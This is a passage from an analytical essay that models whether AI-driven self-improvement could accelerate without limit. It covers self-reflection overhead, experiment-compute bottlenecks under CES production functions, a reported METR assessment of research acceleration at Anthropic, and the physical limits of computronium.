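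Suppose a fixed share h of the compute goes to overhead and progress is proportional to the compute that remains. Every stage then takes 1/(1 − h) times as long. A process that takes 7.7 months without overhead would take 9.7 months with 20% overhead and 15.4 months with 50%. Even with 90% overhead, progress still accelerates, though the process takes more than six years.

Now suppose instead that the usable share shrinks as the system becomes more capable, and equals S^(−a). The growth rate becomes

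r × S^(0.2 − a).

If a is below 0.2, progress still accelerates, but more gradually. If a is exactly 0.2, the usable share of compute halves every five doublings, while the research done with each unit of usable compute becomes twice as fast over the same period. The two effects cancel, so growth is exponential. If a is above 0.2, each doubling takes longer than the one before. The table gives the months needed to reach a given number of doublings.

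| Compute available for improvement | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 5.8 | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| Always half | 11.6 | 14.5 | 15.4 |
| Shrinks with a = 0.1 | 7.7 | 11.6 | 14.5 |
| Shrinks with a = 0.2 | 10.7 | 21.4 | 42.8 |
| Shrinks with a = 0.3 | 15.5 | 46.4 | 231.8 |

A growing overhead slows later doublings the most. When a = 0.3, the first ten doublings take less than three times as long as they would with no overhead, and make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. The next thirty take 18 years. If software has room for only ten more doublings, even an overhead that ends the acceleration may not prevent a very large change within two years.

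The threshold depends on Davidson's uncertain estimate. If the pace doubles every two doublings, *a* would have to exceed 0.5 to end the acceleration. If it doubles every ten, the threshold is only 0.1. The threshold also rises if research depends less on compute. If halving the compute slows research by only 30%, *a* would have to exceed about 0.4.

A single value of *a* may not fit the whole process. If self-understanding became exponentially harder, as Yampolskiy suggests it might, *a* would keep rising with *S* and eventually pass any threshold. *The Explosion Afraid of Itself* (2026) argues that the cost of self-modification compounds faster than linearly, but it measures cost as "expected free energy", not compute. It also assumes an agent that minimises this quantity and is not in desperate circumstances, and it tests the argument only on models with 28 to 1,738 parameters.

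### How to measure the overhead

A laboratory could estimate a from its own records. It would need to know what share of its compute went to improvement and not to overhead, and how efficient its software was, at two different times. If the usable share went from u₁ to u₂ while efficiency rose from S₁ to S₂, then

a = ln(u₁/u₂) / ln(S₂/S₁).

For example, if the usable share fell from 90% to 80% while software became eight times as efficient, *a* would be about 0.06. If the share fell to 60% instead, *a* would be just under 0.2.

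To measure how much compute self-reflection takes, a laboratory would have to separately record the compute it used to inspect models, test changes and repair the damage from bad ones. Total AI spending doesn't separate this from useful research. For example, Willison reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily AI spending at the company rose from near zero in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August, but that sum covers both research and checking.

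Even a separate record could be misleading. A laboratory may test more because testing has become more worthwhile, which would raise its overhead without slowing it down. The overhead share can also stay low while progress slows. A system that follows Russell and Wefald's rule skips any inspection whose expected benefit doesn't justify the compute it uses, so as inspection gets harder, it inspects less and misses more improvements.

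A controlled experiment would avoid both problems. Researchers could plant the same kinds of fault in a series of increasingly capable models and measure how much compute each model needs to find and repair them. If that amount rises much faster than the compute budget, the overhead is likely to become a serious burden.

### Keeping the overhead low

How a system's parts interact affects both how hard the system is to understand and how much checking each change needs. Suppose the number of parts grows in proportion to S, the hardware stays the same, and the system has to check each change against every part the change might affect. If a change to one part might affect all the others, the checking per change doubles whenever S doubles. If checking starts at 1% of the useful work, the acceleration ends when S reaches 25, shortly before the fifth doubling. If each part affects only five others,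 however large the system becomes, checking stays at 1% and the acceleration continues.

Ordinary software often has this modular structure. AlphaEvolve's faster multiplication routine has to produce the same products as the old one, so engineers can check the routine without examining the rest of the training system. Trained weights are less modular. In Anand's experiments, editing particular facts in a model also made it worse at judging unrelated evidence. A system could therefore keep *a* low by making most of its improvements in code or by favouring modular successors.

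Partial self-models also reduce the compute needed for reflection. If the 100,000-token record of a system's abilities and typical failures doubled in length whenever S doubled, it would contain about 100 million tokens after ten doublings. Reading all of it would still take the illustrative model one 600,000th of the training run's compute, and the system would normally need to read only the entries relevant to the change it was considering.

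## Compute for experiments as a limit on AI-driven research

A self-improving system may need little compute to inspect itself, but it still has to test its ideas. Nobody can tell from a description whether a new arrangement of layers or a new mix of training text will improve a large network. Researchers therefore use chips to train small networks with and without the change, and repeat the comparison at larger sizes if the result looks good. If a laboratory's researchers are AI systems, better software can make them smarter and cheaper to run, but it doesn't add chips for testing their ideas.

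People who study self-improvement take compute for experiments more seriously as a possible limit than any other overhead. Ideas also get harder to find, so each further gain may need more experiments than the last. If the sceptics are right, AI researchers would speed up progress until their experiments were about as efficient as possible, and then progress on the same hardware would slow down.

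### How laboratories divide their compute

Experiment compute is what a laboratory uses for trial runs rather than for the final training run of a released model. Published figures for it conflict. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and similar ratios for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 family of models. The other 90% covers all training that did not directly affect the weights of a public product. But *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

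For a laboratory that trains the illustrative model, the 90% figure implies about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP of experiments, nine times the compute of the training run. The press report implies 4 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the training run's compute. Different definitions probably explain part of this 27-fold gap.

The gap matters because AI researchers also need chips. If 100,000 AI researchers together used as much compute as the illustrative training run, a laboratory with the larger experiment budget could run them all by giving up a ninth of its experiments. A laboratory with the smaller budget could run only a third of them, even if it gave up every experiment.

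Laboratories are moving compute towards AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. They found no public data on the share itself, so the rise could have been from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.3% to 30%. The OpenAI chart that Willison reproduced gives a better idea of the scale, since the median researcher's $600 a day comes to $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. But a dollar figure per researcher doesn't show how many experiments the same chips could have run.

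### When extra researchers stop helping

Economists have a standard formula for how far a plentiful input can make up for a scarce one. Let L stand for research labour, human or artificial, E for experiment compute and Y for the pace of software progress, and let all three equal 1 today. If the two inputs have equal weight, the "constant elasticity of substitution" (CES) production function is

Y = (½ × E^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

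The number ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a cost-minimizing laboratory will use about σ% more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, so a laboratory short of one can use more of the other instead. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the inputs are complements, so adding more of only one eventually produces almost no further gain.

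Suppose a laboratory multiplies its research labour by 1,000 and keeps its experiment compute at 1. If ρ is −0.5, L^ρ is 0.032, and

Y = (0.5 + 0.016)^(−2) = 3.8.

Progress becomes less than four times as fast. With infinite labour, L^ρ would fall to zero and Y would be 0.5^(−2) = 4, so the laboratory has already come close to the ceiling. If ρ is 0.5 instead, L^ρ is 31.6, and

Y = (0.5 + 15.8)^2 = 266.

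Here there is no ceiling, and more labour always brings much faster progress. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes Y = √(E × L), which economists call a Cobb–Douglas function. It has no ceiling either, but doubling the pace takes four times the labour. The table shows the pace of progress for several values of ρ with experiment compute held fixed.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
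|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,500 | none |

The rows differ little at first. With ten times the labour, a laboratory with a ceiling of 4 makes progress about three quarters as fast as one with no ceiling. The table also leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which would slow progress further once the pace stopped rising.

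### Why AI research may differ from manufacturing

Davidson sets out the objection in these terms in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and then argues against it. He discusses a calculation by Epoch AI that uses an estimate of σ from a study of labour and capital in US manufacturing. The estimate was 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4. If AI research worked the same way, no number of AI researchers, however clever, could speed up progress more than about sixfold. Davidson reports that economists' estimates for ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum speed-up between about 2 and about 100 times.

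He doubts that these figures apply. They come from settings in which labour per unit of capital varies only about twofold, whereas a software intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one instead of the typical one.

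Estimates over longer periods also put ρ closer to 0. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that firms cannot use a sudden supply of workers well until they invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Fast AI researchers might find such methods within days or weeks. In the extreme case, enough of them could do an experiment's arithmetic by thought alone, so labour can in principle replace compute completely. Davidson says this would not be feasible in practice. The illustrative model needs two trillion times as much compute to write out its own arithmetic as to run it.

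Davidson's more practical point is that the experiments research needs can come to use less compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can train twice as many test networks of a given ability on the same chips. Both inputs to research then grow during an explosion, though the hardware does not. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that their number stays the same because the largest models grow too. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, since the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This reply is good but not decisive, because the number of researchers rose over the same period and may have hidden the effect.

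Davidson also considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because trillions of extremely capable researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop hopeless ones early and optimise all the laboratory's software. He admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling, and nobody has been able to test what such researchers would achieve. Finally, he argues that a laboratory needs only one route to better AI that doesn't require many experiments, such as better scaffolds, whereas the CES formula treats compute as necessary for every route.

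Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, so the shortage of compute would probably not stop an explosion in its early stages but might well do so later. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware, at 10–40%. He thinks the exact value of ρ within this range matters little until labour has grown much more than a thousandfold. The table suggests that it matters sooner, since a thousandfold increase in labour makes progress 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ is 0.

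### What four laboratories' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They first worked out what it would decide. In their model, the quality of a laboratory's algorithms, A, grows at the rate

θ × A^φ × F^λ.

F is the research effort from a CES function of compute and labour, θ is a constant, and λ is at most 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If φ is below 1, each proportional improvement gets harder to find as algorithms get better. Whether growth becomes explosive once AI can do all the research depends on σ:

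| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |

Here γ is the weight of compute in research. If φ is 0.4, λ is 0.7 and γ is 0.5, the sum in the top row is 1.1, so growth is explosive, and the sum in the middle row is 0.75, so it is not. In the bottom row, growth is explosive only if φ is above 1, which would mean that a fixed team of human researchers could already produce explosive growth without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, so they consider σ the crucial number.

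To estimate σ, which measures how well compute can replace staff, they collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. If companies minimise their costs, σ can be inferred from how they respond to prices. The basic version, which measures compute in FLOP, gives σ = 2.58. The other version measures compute by how many experiments it could run at the scale of the company's largest models, and gives σ = −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without compute for more experiments at that scale.

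A hypothetical example shows how the same spending can give both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a laboratory responds by buying 100 times as much of it per employee. If compute is measured in FLOP, σ is 2, because a tenfold fall in price led to a hundredfold (10²) rise in quantity. Now suppose each large experiment also needs 100 times as much compute as before. Each one then costs ten times as much relative to wages, but the laboratory still runs the same number per employee. It has not replaced any experiments with extra staff, so σ measured in experiments is 0.

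Neither estimate can settle the argument. The basic version has better data, but accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the result, which should not have happened if the basic version were right. The other version depends heavily on the assumption that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year. Whitfill and Wu assumed this because they had only the one press report on how OpenAI divided its compute. The estimate would still hold if the true ratio were different but constant, but it could be badly wrong if the ratio changed, because the assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages are estimates from job postings and similar sources.

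In the version with large experiments, Davidson's argument about experiments that need less compute depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small networks. If better algorithms make the final training run and the trial runs more effective by the same proportion, researchers can still run only the same number of trials near the size of the final run. If their ability to learn from small networks stayed fixed, Whitfill and Wu's conditions would not change, but AI researchers who got steadily better at it could run more experiments on the same chips.

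### The strength of the whole loop

A laboratory could have a low σ and still be far from its ceiling, so it also helps to measure how strong the feedback is now. Cunningham and colleagues do this by multiplying three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The first is the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the response of AI capabilities to algorithmic efficiency. They measure capabilities with Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that raising it by one point takes algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. The third is the response of research to better AI. With a return to research of 1, the loop sustains itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

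Their rough estimate, from reports of how much AI helps engineers, is about 9% since coding agents appeared. The strength of the loop would then be 0.09/0.15, or about 0.6, and a self-sustaining acceleration needs more than 1. But the figure has been rising. In a METR note, two of the economists call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They do not find the evidence overwhelming for any particular bottleneck, whether experiments, other compute or data, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

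In this model, a shortage of experiment compute would make the third elasticity fall as AI gets better. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that elasticity another way. They multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by a number between 0.15 and 0.3, which reflects how far a better model can stand in for more copies of a worse one. With 0.3, a laboratory would have to spend half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold. With 0.15, it would have to spend practically all of it, leaving little for experiments. Both numbers come from older studies and could be far off for current models.

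Research may also stall because AI speeds up only part of it. Suppose training requires two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total to 55%, and making it a thousand times as efficient cuts the total to just over 50%, so the overall gain never exceeds a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, with AI helping most with tasks where checking a result takes little compute, such as making a model run faster. Testing a new architecture takes much more compute.

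All of these calculations hold hardware fixed or treat its growth as given, but better AI earns money that buys more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models this economic loop along with a technological one, in which progress in one area of research raises productivity in others. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this if automation spreads to further tasks fast enough.

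This result only partly answers the compute objection. If a laboratory can solve a chip shortage by buying more chips, the shortage will slow an acceleration without ending it. But the delay could be long, because factories and power stations take years to build, and an intelligence explosion that took six years would be very different from one that took six months.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

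The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. The assessment also draws on data that outsiders do not normally see: the benchmark scores of unreleased models, the compute used for different kinds of training, the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms, its headcount, and its spending on AI agents.

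The main estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has become roughly twice as fast, but it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate can range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that including other laboratories' models lowers it to 1.4.

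METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the present speed-up (tentatively about 80%) to AI, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. People still run the research, mainly using AI as an assistant. METR also looked for limits that could stop further progress in the next 12 months, and found no evidence of a significant one in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data.

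If that last finding is right, the experiment bottleneck is not yet close at Anthropic. But METR is not confident in it, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Outsiders cannot check the finding either, because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material from the public version, took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this included the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's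 judgement more than it should.

METR also lists reasons its estimate of the pace could be wrong. It could be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which makes the past year look better by comparison. It could be too low because some growth rates have risen again recently, and because the index has sometimes understated how much more useful a model is in practice.

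### What a doubling says about larger accelerations

If AI doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have more than doubled researchers' speed, because progress also depends on compute. METR (2026) guessed in a July note that overall research would double in speed when AI made researchers about 3.5 times as productive.

Cotra (2026) gives a higher figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Capabilities depend on both training compute and compute multipliers. Since training compute did not speed up, she reasons that the multipliers must have arrived more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times, and she uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, as in the Cobb–Douglas formula, the speed-up in labour has to be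 the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. By now it may have to be about 10 times, because several months of faster research have used up the easier ideas sooner.

Cotra's calculation assumes that ρ is 0. The next table shows by what factor a laboratory would have to increase its labour to achieve a given speed-up in software progress under other assumptions, again with experiment compute fixed.

| ρ | For 2 times the pace | For 3 times | For 10 times |
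|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| −0.5 | 5.8 | 42 | impossible |
| −0.2 | 4.5 | 12 | 810 |
| −0.1 | 4.2 | 10 | 200 |
| 0 | 4 | 9 | 100 |

A doubling is consistent with every value of ρ in the table except −1, so it counts against the most pessimistic economic estimates. It provides very little evidence about whether progress could become ten times as fast, because a laboratory that will never exceed four times the old pace could look much the same today as one that will eventually reach a hundred times.

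Measuring how much more productive the researchers have become might help tell these cases apart. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the most capable internal model put their gain at about 12 times on average. If software progress had tripled, that would fit a ρ of about −0.2 or higher much better than −0.5. But the figure comes from informal polls, and METR considered the answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Respondents gave their answers little thought, and some of the extra work may not have been worth much.

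Hardware also grew during the year METR studied. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. In the CES formula, tripling experiment compute also triples the ceiling, so a laboratory that keeps buying chips can speed up for longer than one that relies on software improvements alone. Anthropic's doubling is therefore stronger evidence about what AI can add to a growing laboratory than about a software intelligence explosion.

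The pace of AI progress has also nearly doubled before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came at roughly the same time as reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. So a new method can raise the pace for years without setting off further accelerations. The recent doubling is different if AI caused most of it, because better AI could then cause the next one. A second doubling with about the same growth in compute would be much stronger evidence than the first, since it would rule out any ceiling on the speedup below 4x.

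A laboratory could find out sooner by experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, with AI labour as a cheaper replacement for people, or asking managers how much faster they would work with twice as much of either. The changes would have to be large, because doubling the labour speeds up progress by 37% if ρ is −0.5 and by 41% if it is 0, a difference no survey of managers could detect. With 100 times the labour and the same compute, progress would be 3.3 times as fast if ρ is −0.5 and 10 times as fast if it is 0. A laboratory could run a test of that size by giving one small team 100 times as many AI agents, though it could not hire 100 times as many people.

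## Computronium and the physical limits of computing

Computronium is a hypothetical material arranged to compute as well as physics allows. It represents the limit of what a laboratory short of compute could gain by waiting for better chips instead of buying more. Whether it would remove the overhead of self-reflection depends on how much faster than a chip it could be, and on which parts of that overhead extra speed would reduce.

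### A word with two meanings

The word "computronium" first described a real machine, CAM-8, which the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli and the physicist Norman Margolus began to develop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1980s. CAM-8 was designed to run cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which repeatedly updates its state by a fixed rule that depends only on nearby cells. With suitable rules, the grid can simulate a flowing liquid or a chemical reaction. Chen (2021), in the newsletter of the American Physical Society, reports that Toffoli and Margolus coined the term "programmable matter" for CAM-8 in 1991.

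Sources differ on who coined "computronium". The word is commonly credited to Toffoli and Margolus in 1991, the year *Science* published Ivan Amato's article *Speculating in Precious Computronium*. But it had already appeared as the title of a Science News article, *Computronium* (1990), on 17 February 1990. In that article, also by Amato and quoted in Wiktionary's *computronium*, Toffoli says he thinks of CAM-8 as computronium, an "element" that can mimic all the others. When someone asked Eugen Leitl in November 1998 whether he had coined the word, Leitl (1998) replied by quoting Margolus. Bradbury (2002), in *Computronium*, a message to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, credited the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas with inventing it in May 1999 and asked whether anyone knew of an older use. Toffoli is the most likely source, though he may have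 picked the word up from a colleague.

The second meaning is the best possible computer for a given amount of matter. Margolus was using the word this way by 1992, when he compared the shrinking of computers to refining an ore and asked whether anyone could reach "100% pure 'Computronium'". Margolus (1999) predicted in *Crystalline Computation* that the most powerful general-purpose computers of the distant future would be crystal-like arrays of identical elements. He wrote that if the elements were the size of molecules, a small chunk would outperform all the computers then in the world.

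The two meanings are connected. Margolus (1993) argues in *CAM-8* that only machines whose parts interact with their neighbours, as in a cellular automaton, can reach the greatest density of computation that physics allows. A programmable grid could therefore also be the densest computer. But CAM-8 used ordinary electronics, so it was computronium only in the first sense.

The Extropians took up the second sense. Bradbury quotes a glossary by Yudkowsky, who thought that a computer with hundreds or thousands of atoms in each working part was probably too primitive to count as computronium. His typical example was a three-dimensional cellular automaton in which every atom takes part in the computation. In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005), a character proposes turning all available "dumb matter" into computronium and thinking with it. A co-founder of the Extropy Institute wrote in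 a reader comment in the Roots of Progress newsletter that Stross said he got the novel's many ideas from years of reading the Extropians' list.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer has to give off heat when it erases information. Before the erasure a bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 in either case. The laws of physics never merge two microscopic states into one, so the difference between them has to go somewhere, and it usually ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The minimum energy for each bit is

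E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Erasing all 2 terabytes of the illustrative model's weights would take at least 5 × 10^−8 joules, which is far too little to notice.

Real chips need much more energy than Landauer's minimum. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how efficient the present type of silicon chip could become. A transistor has to use 10 to 100 times that minimum to store a bit reliably, and a chip also uses energy to charge its wires. Sending one bit across a chip takes about four times as much energy as a 16-bit arithmetic operation, and fetching one from memory takes about 30 times as much. Their central estimate for the limit is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations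 per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips.

If the illustrative training run used only four-bit operations, it would need about 1.4 million kilowatt-hours on chips as efficient as those of 2023, and 7,000 at the limit for silicon. Ho and colleagues think an ideal four-bit multiplier would have to switch roughly 30 transistors. If each operation erased 30 bits, Landauer's minimum for the whole run would be 3 kilowatt-hours.

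A computer can avoid even this minimum if it never erases anything. Margolus gives a simple example on a grid coloured like a chessboard. Each step holds the black cells fixed and flips every white cell that has exactly two 1s among its four neighbours. Applying the same step again flips the same cells back, because their neighbours have not changed, so every past state can be recovered from the present one. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done using only reversible steps, so in principle computing needs no minimum amount of energy. Correcting errors still requires some energy, because the computer has to erase the record of each error.

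### Limits on speed and memory

Another limit applies to reversible computers too. Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a clearly distinguishable state, such as from 0 to 1. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. The most operations a computer can perform per second is therefore

2E / πħ,

or about 6 × 10^33 for each joule. Dividing the work among more parts doesn't raise the total. If a thousand logic gates share the energy that one gate had, each runs a thousand times more slowly.

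Memory has a limit as well. The Bekenstein bound says that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre, this comes to about 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd combined such limits in a thought experiment about a one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop" that uses all its energy for computing. By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Lloyd based his memory estimate of about 2 × 10^31 bits on the states that radiation filling the litre could take, so it is far below the Bekenstein bound, which only a black hole reaches.

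These figures are bounds, and Lloyd does not offer a design. To use all its energy, the laptop would have to convert its matter into radiation at more than 500 million kelvins, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Science News' *Going to digital extremes* describes the result as a computer on its "first and only run". Lloyd's calculation also assumes perfect control of every particle. If even one operation in 10^10 went wrong, removing the errors would require 4 × 10^26 watts, about the Sun's total output.

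Small quantum computers already switch their bits as fast as the formula allows for the energy those bits use. They are slower than the laptop because nearly all their energy is in the mass of their atoms and isn't used for computing.

### Comparison with an AI chip

Lloyd also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter, which is a better model for computronium. It contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored one bit and took part in 10^15 operations per second, the total would be 10^40 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 16-bit FLOP per second. Newer chips are several times faster, which makes little difference on this scale. Computronium therefore seems to be 10^25 times as fast as an H100.

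But Lloyd counts operations on single bits, and a FLOP takes many of those. By Ho and colleagues' rough scaling, a 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors. Each logic gate uses a few transistors, so one FLOP takes on the order of 1,000 bit operations. That lowers computronium's speed to about 10^37 FLOP per second and its advantage to a factor of about 10^22.

Heat could reduce the advantage much further. If every operation erased one bit at room temperature, 10^40 operations per second would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, more than 100 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If cooling could remove only one kilowatt, roughly the heat of a modern AI chip, a kilogram of matter could erase only 3.5 × 10^23 bits per second, which is about 350,000 times the speed of an H100 by the same conversion.

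Margolus's prediction about a small chunk therefore depends on reversible computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the world's AI chips have the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s. A kilogram of computronium that erased a bit at every step and had a kilowatt of cooling would do about a fortieth as much computing as those chips. A fully reversible kilogram would do hundreds of trillions of times more than the chips.

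### What more speed does to overhead

If a system moved to reversible computronium and stayed the same size, it could perform almost any fixed amount of self-inspection. Training and labelling the catalogue with a billion features per layer would take less than a billionth of a second at the material's full capacity. Even one operation for every combination of three weights in the illustrative model, 10^36 in all, would take only a tenth of a second.

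The share of compute spent on inspection would stay the same, however, because training would speed up by the same factor. If the system then grew to use its new hardware, it would also have more weights to inspect. With 10^22 times the compute and 20 training tokens per weight, it could have 10^11 times as many weights. Inspecting every pair of weights would take the same small share of the training compute as before. For every combination of three weights, the ratio of inspection compute to training compute would be 10^11 times as high as before.

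Better hardware raises the size at which a growing overhead becomes a problem, but it doesn't stop the overhead from growing. The delay can still be long. On a fixed budget, a 10^22-fold increase in speed lets a system inspect every combination of three weights in a network about 20 million times as large, which is about 24 doublings in size.

Exhaustive search gains far less, because each extra bit of program length doubles the number of programs to try. Even the uncorrected figure of 10^25 is only about 2^83, so a system that could search all 100-bit programs in a given time could search all 183-bit programs in the same time after the speedup. The extra 83 bits hold about ten characters of text. The table gives the gain for each kind of computer, counting 1,000 bit operations per FLOP.

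| Computer | FLOP per second | Speed relative to an H100 | Extra bits of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10^15 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 kg, erasing bits, 1 kilowatt of cooling | 3.5 × 10^20 | 350,000 | 18 |
| 1 kg of ordinary matter, fully reversible | 10^37 | 10^22 | 73 |
| Lloyd's ultimate laptop | 5 × 10^47 | 5 × 10^32 | 109 |

In an exhaustive search for circuits, a small increase in circuit size would cancel out such a gain. With the illustrative model and a 100-token prompt, fully reversible computronium would take about five seconds to test every choice of 10 components out of 1,000, but more than 200 billion years to test every choice of 20.

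Blind proof search is also infeasible. Hutter's algorithm needs 10^300 steps for a 1,000-bit proof, but the ultimate laptop would have performed fewer than 10^69 steps if it had been running since the Big Bang.

### Signal delay and heat grow with size

No signal travels faster than light, so signals take longer to reach every part of a larger computer. This already affects chip design. Ho and colleagues note that light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100.

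The illustrative training run has 5 million steps, and each step crosses 130 layers in both directions, which makes 1.3 billion stages in sequence. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross a computer 10 centimetres wide, so if every stage had to wait for one signal to cross the whole computer, the waits would add up to 0.43 seconds. They would add up to seven minutes in a computer 100 metres wide and about 21 months in one the size of the Earth. Fully reversible computronium would take about 10^−11 seconds to do the arithmetic itself if all of it could run at once.

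A designer could keep a network this small in a tiny volume instead of spreading it across a planet, and could run an enormous number of them side by side with few messages between distant ones. Signal delay therefore hinders one huge mind that has to use all of its parts together much more than it hinders a population of small ones.

Collecting a complete self-description in one place would also be slow. Lloyd considers a memory of 10^23 bits that is read at 10^12 bits per second, so one full reading would take more than 3,000 years. Such a system would need many parallel channels, or it would have to inspect each part in place and pass on only a short summary.

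Heat also gets harder to remove as a computer grows, because it builds up throughout the volume but has to leave through the surface. Doubling a computer's dimensions gives it eight times the volume, and so eight times the memory, but only four times the surface. If it erases bits as it works, and each square metre of surface can carry away only a fixed amount of heat, it can perform only four times as many operations per second.

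This means that even the simplest self-inspection takes a larger share of compute as the computer grows. With one kilowatt of cooling, the kilogram computer needs about 29 seconds to perform one operation on each of its 10^25 bits. If it does this once a day, the check takes 0.03% of its compute. A computer 1,000 times as wide would need eight hours, or a third of its compute. Cooling channels would help, but they would push the parts further apart and lengthen signal delays. Margolus expects arrays of reversible elements to avoid most of this heat, which is one of his main reasons for proposing them.

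### Somebody has to build it first

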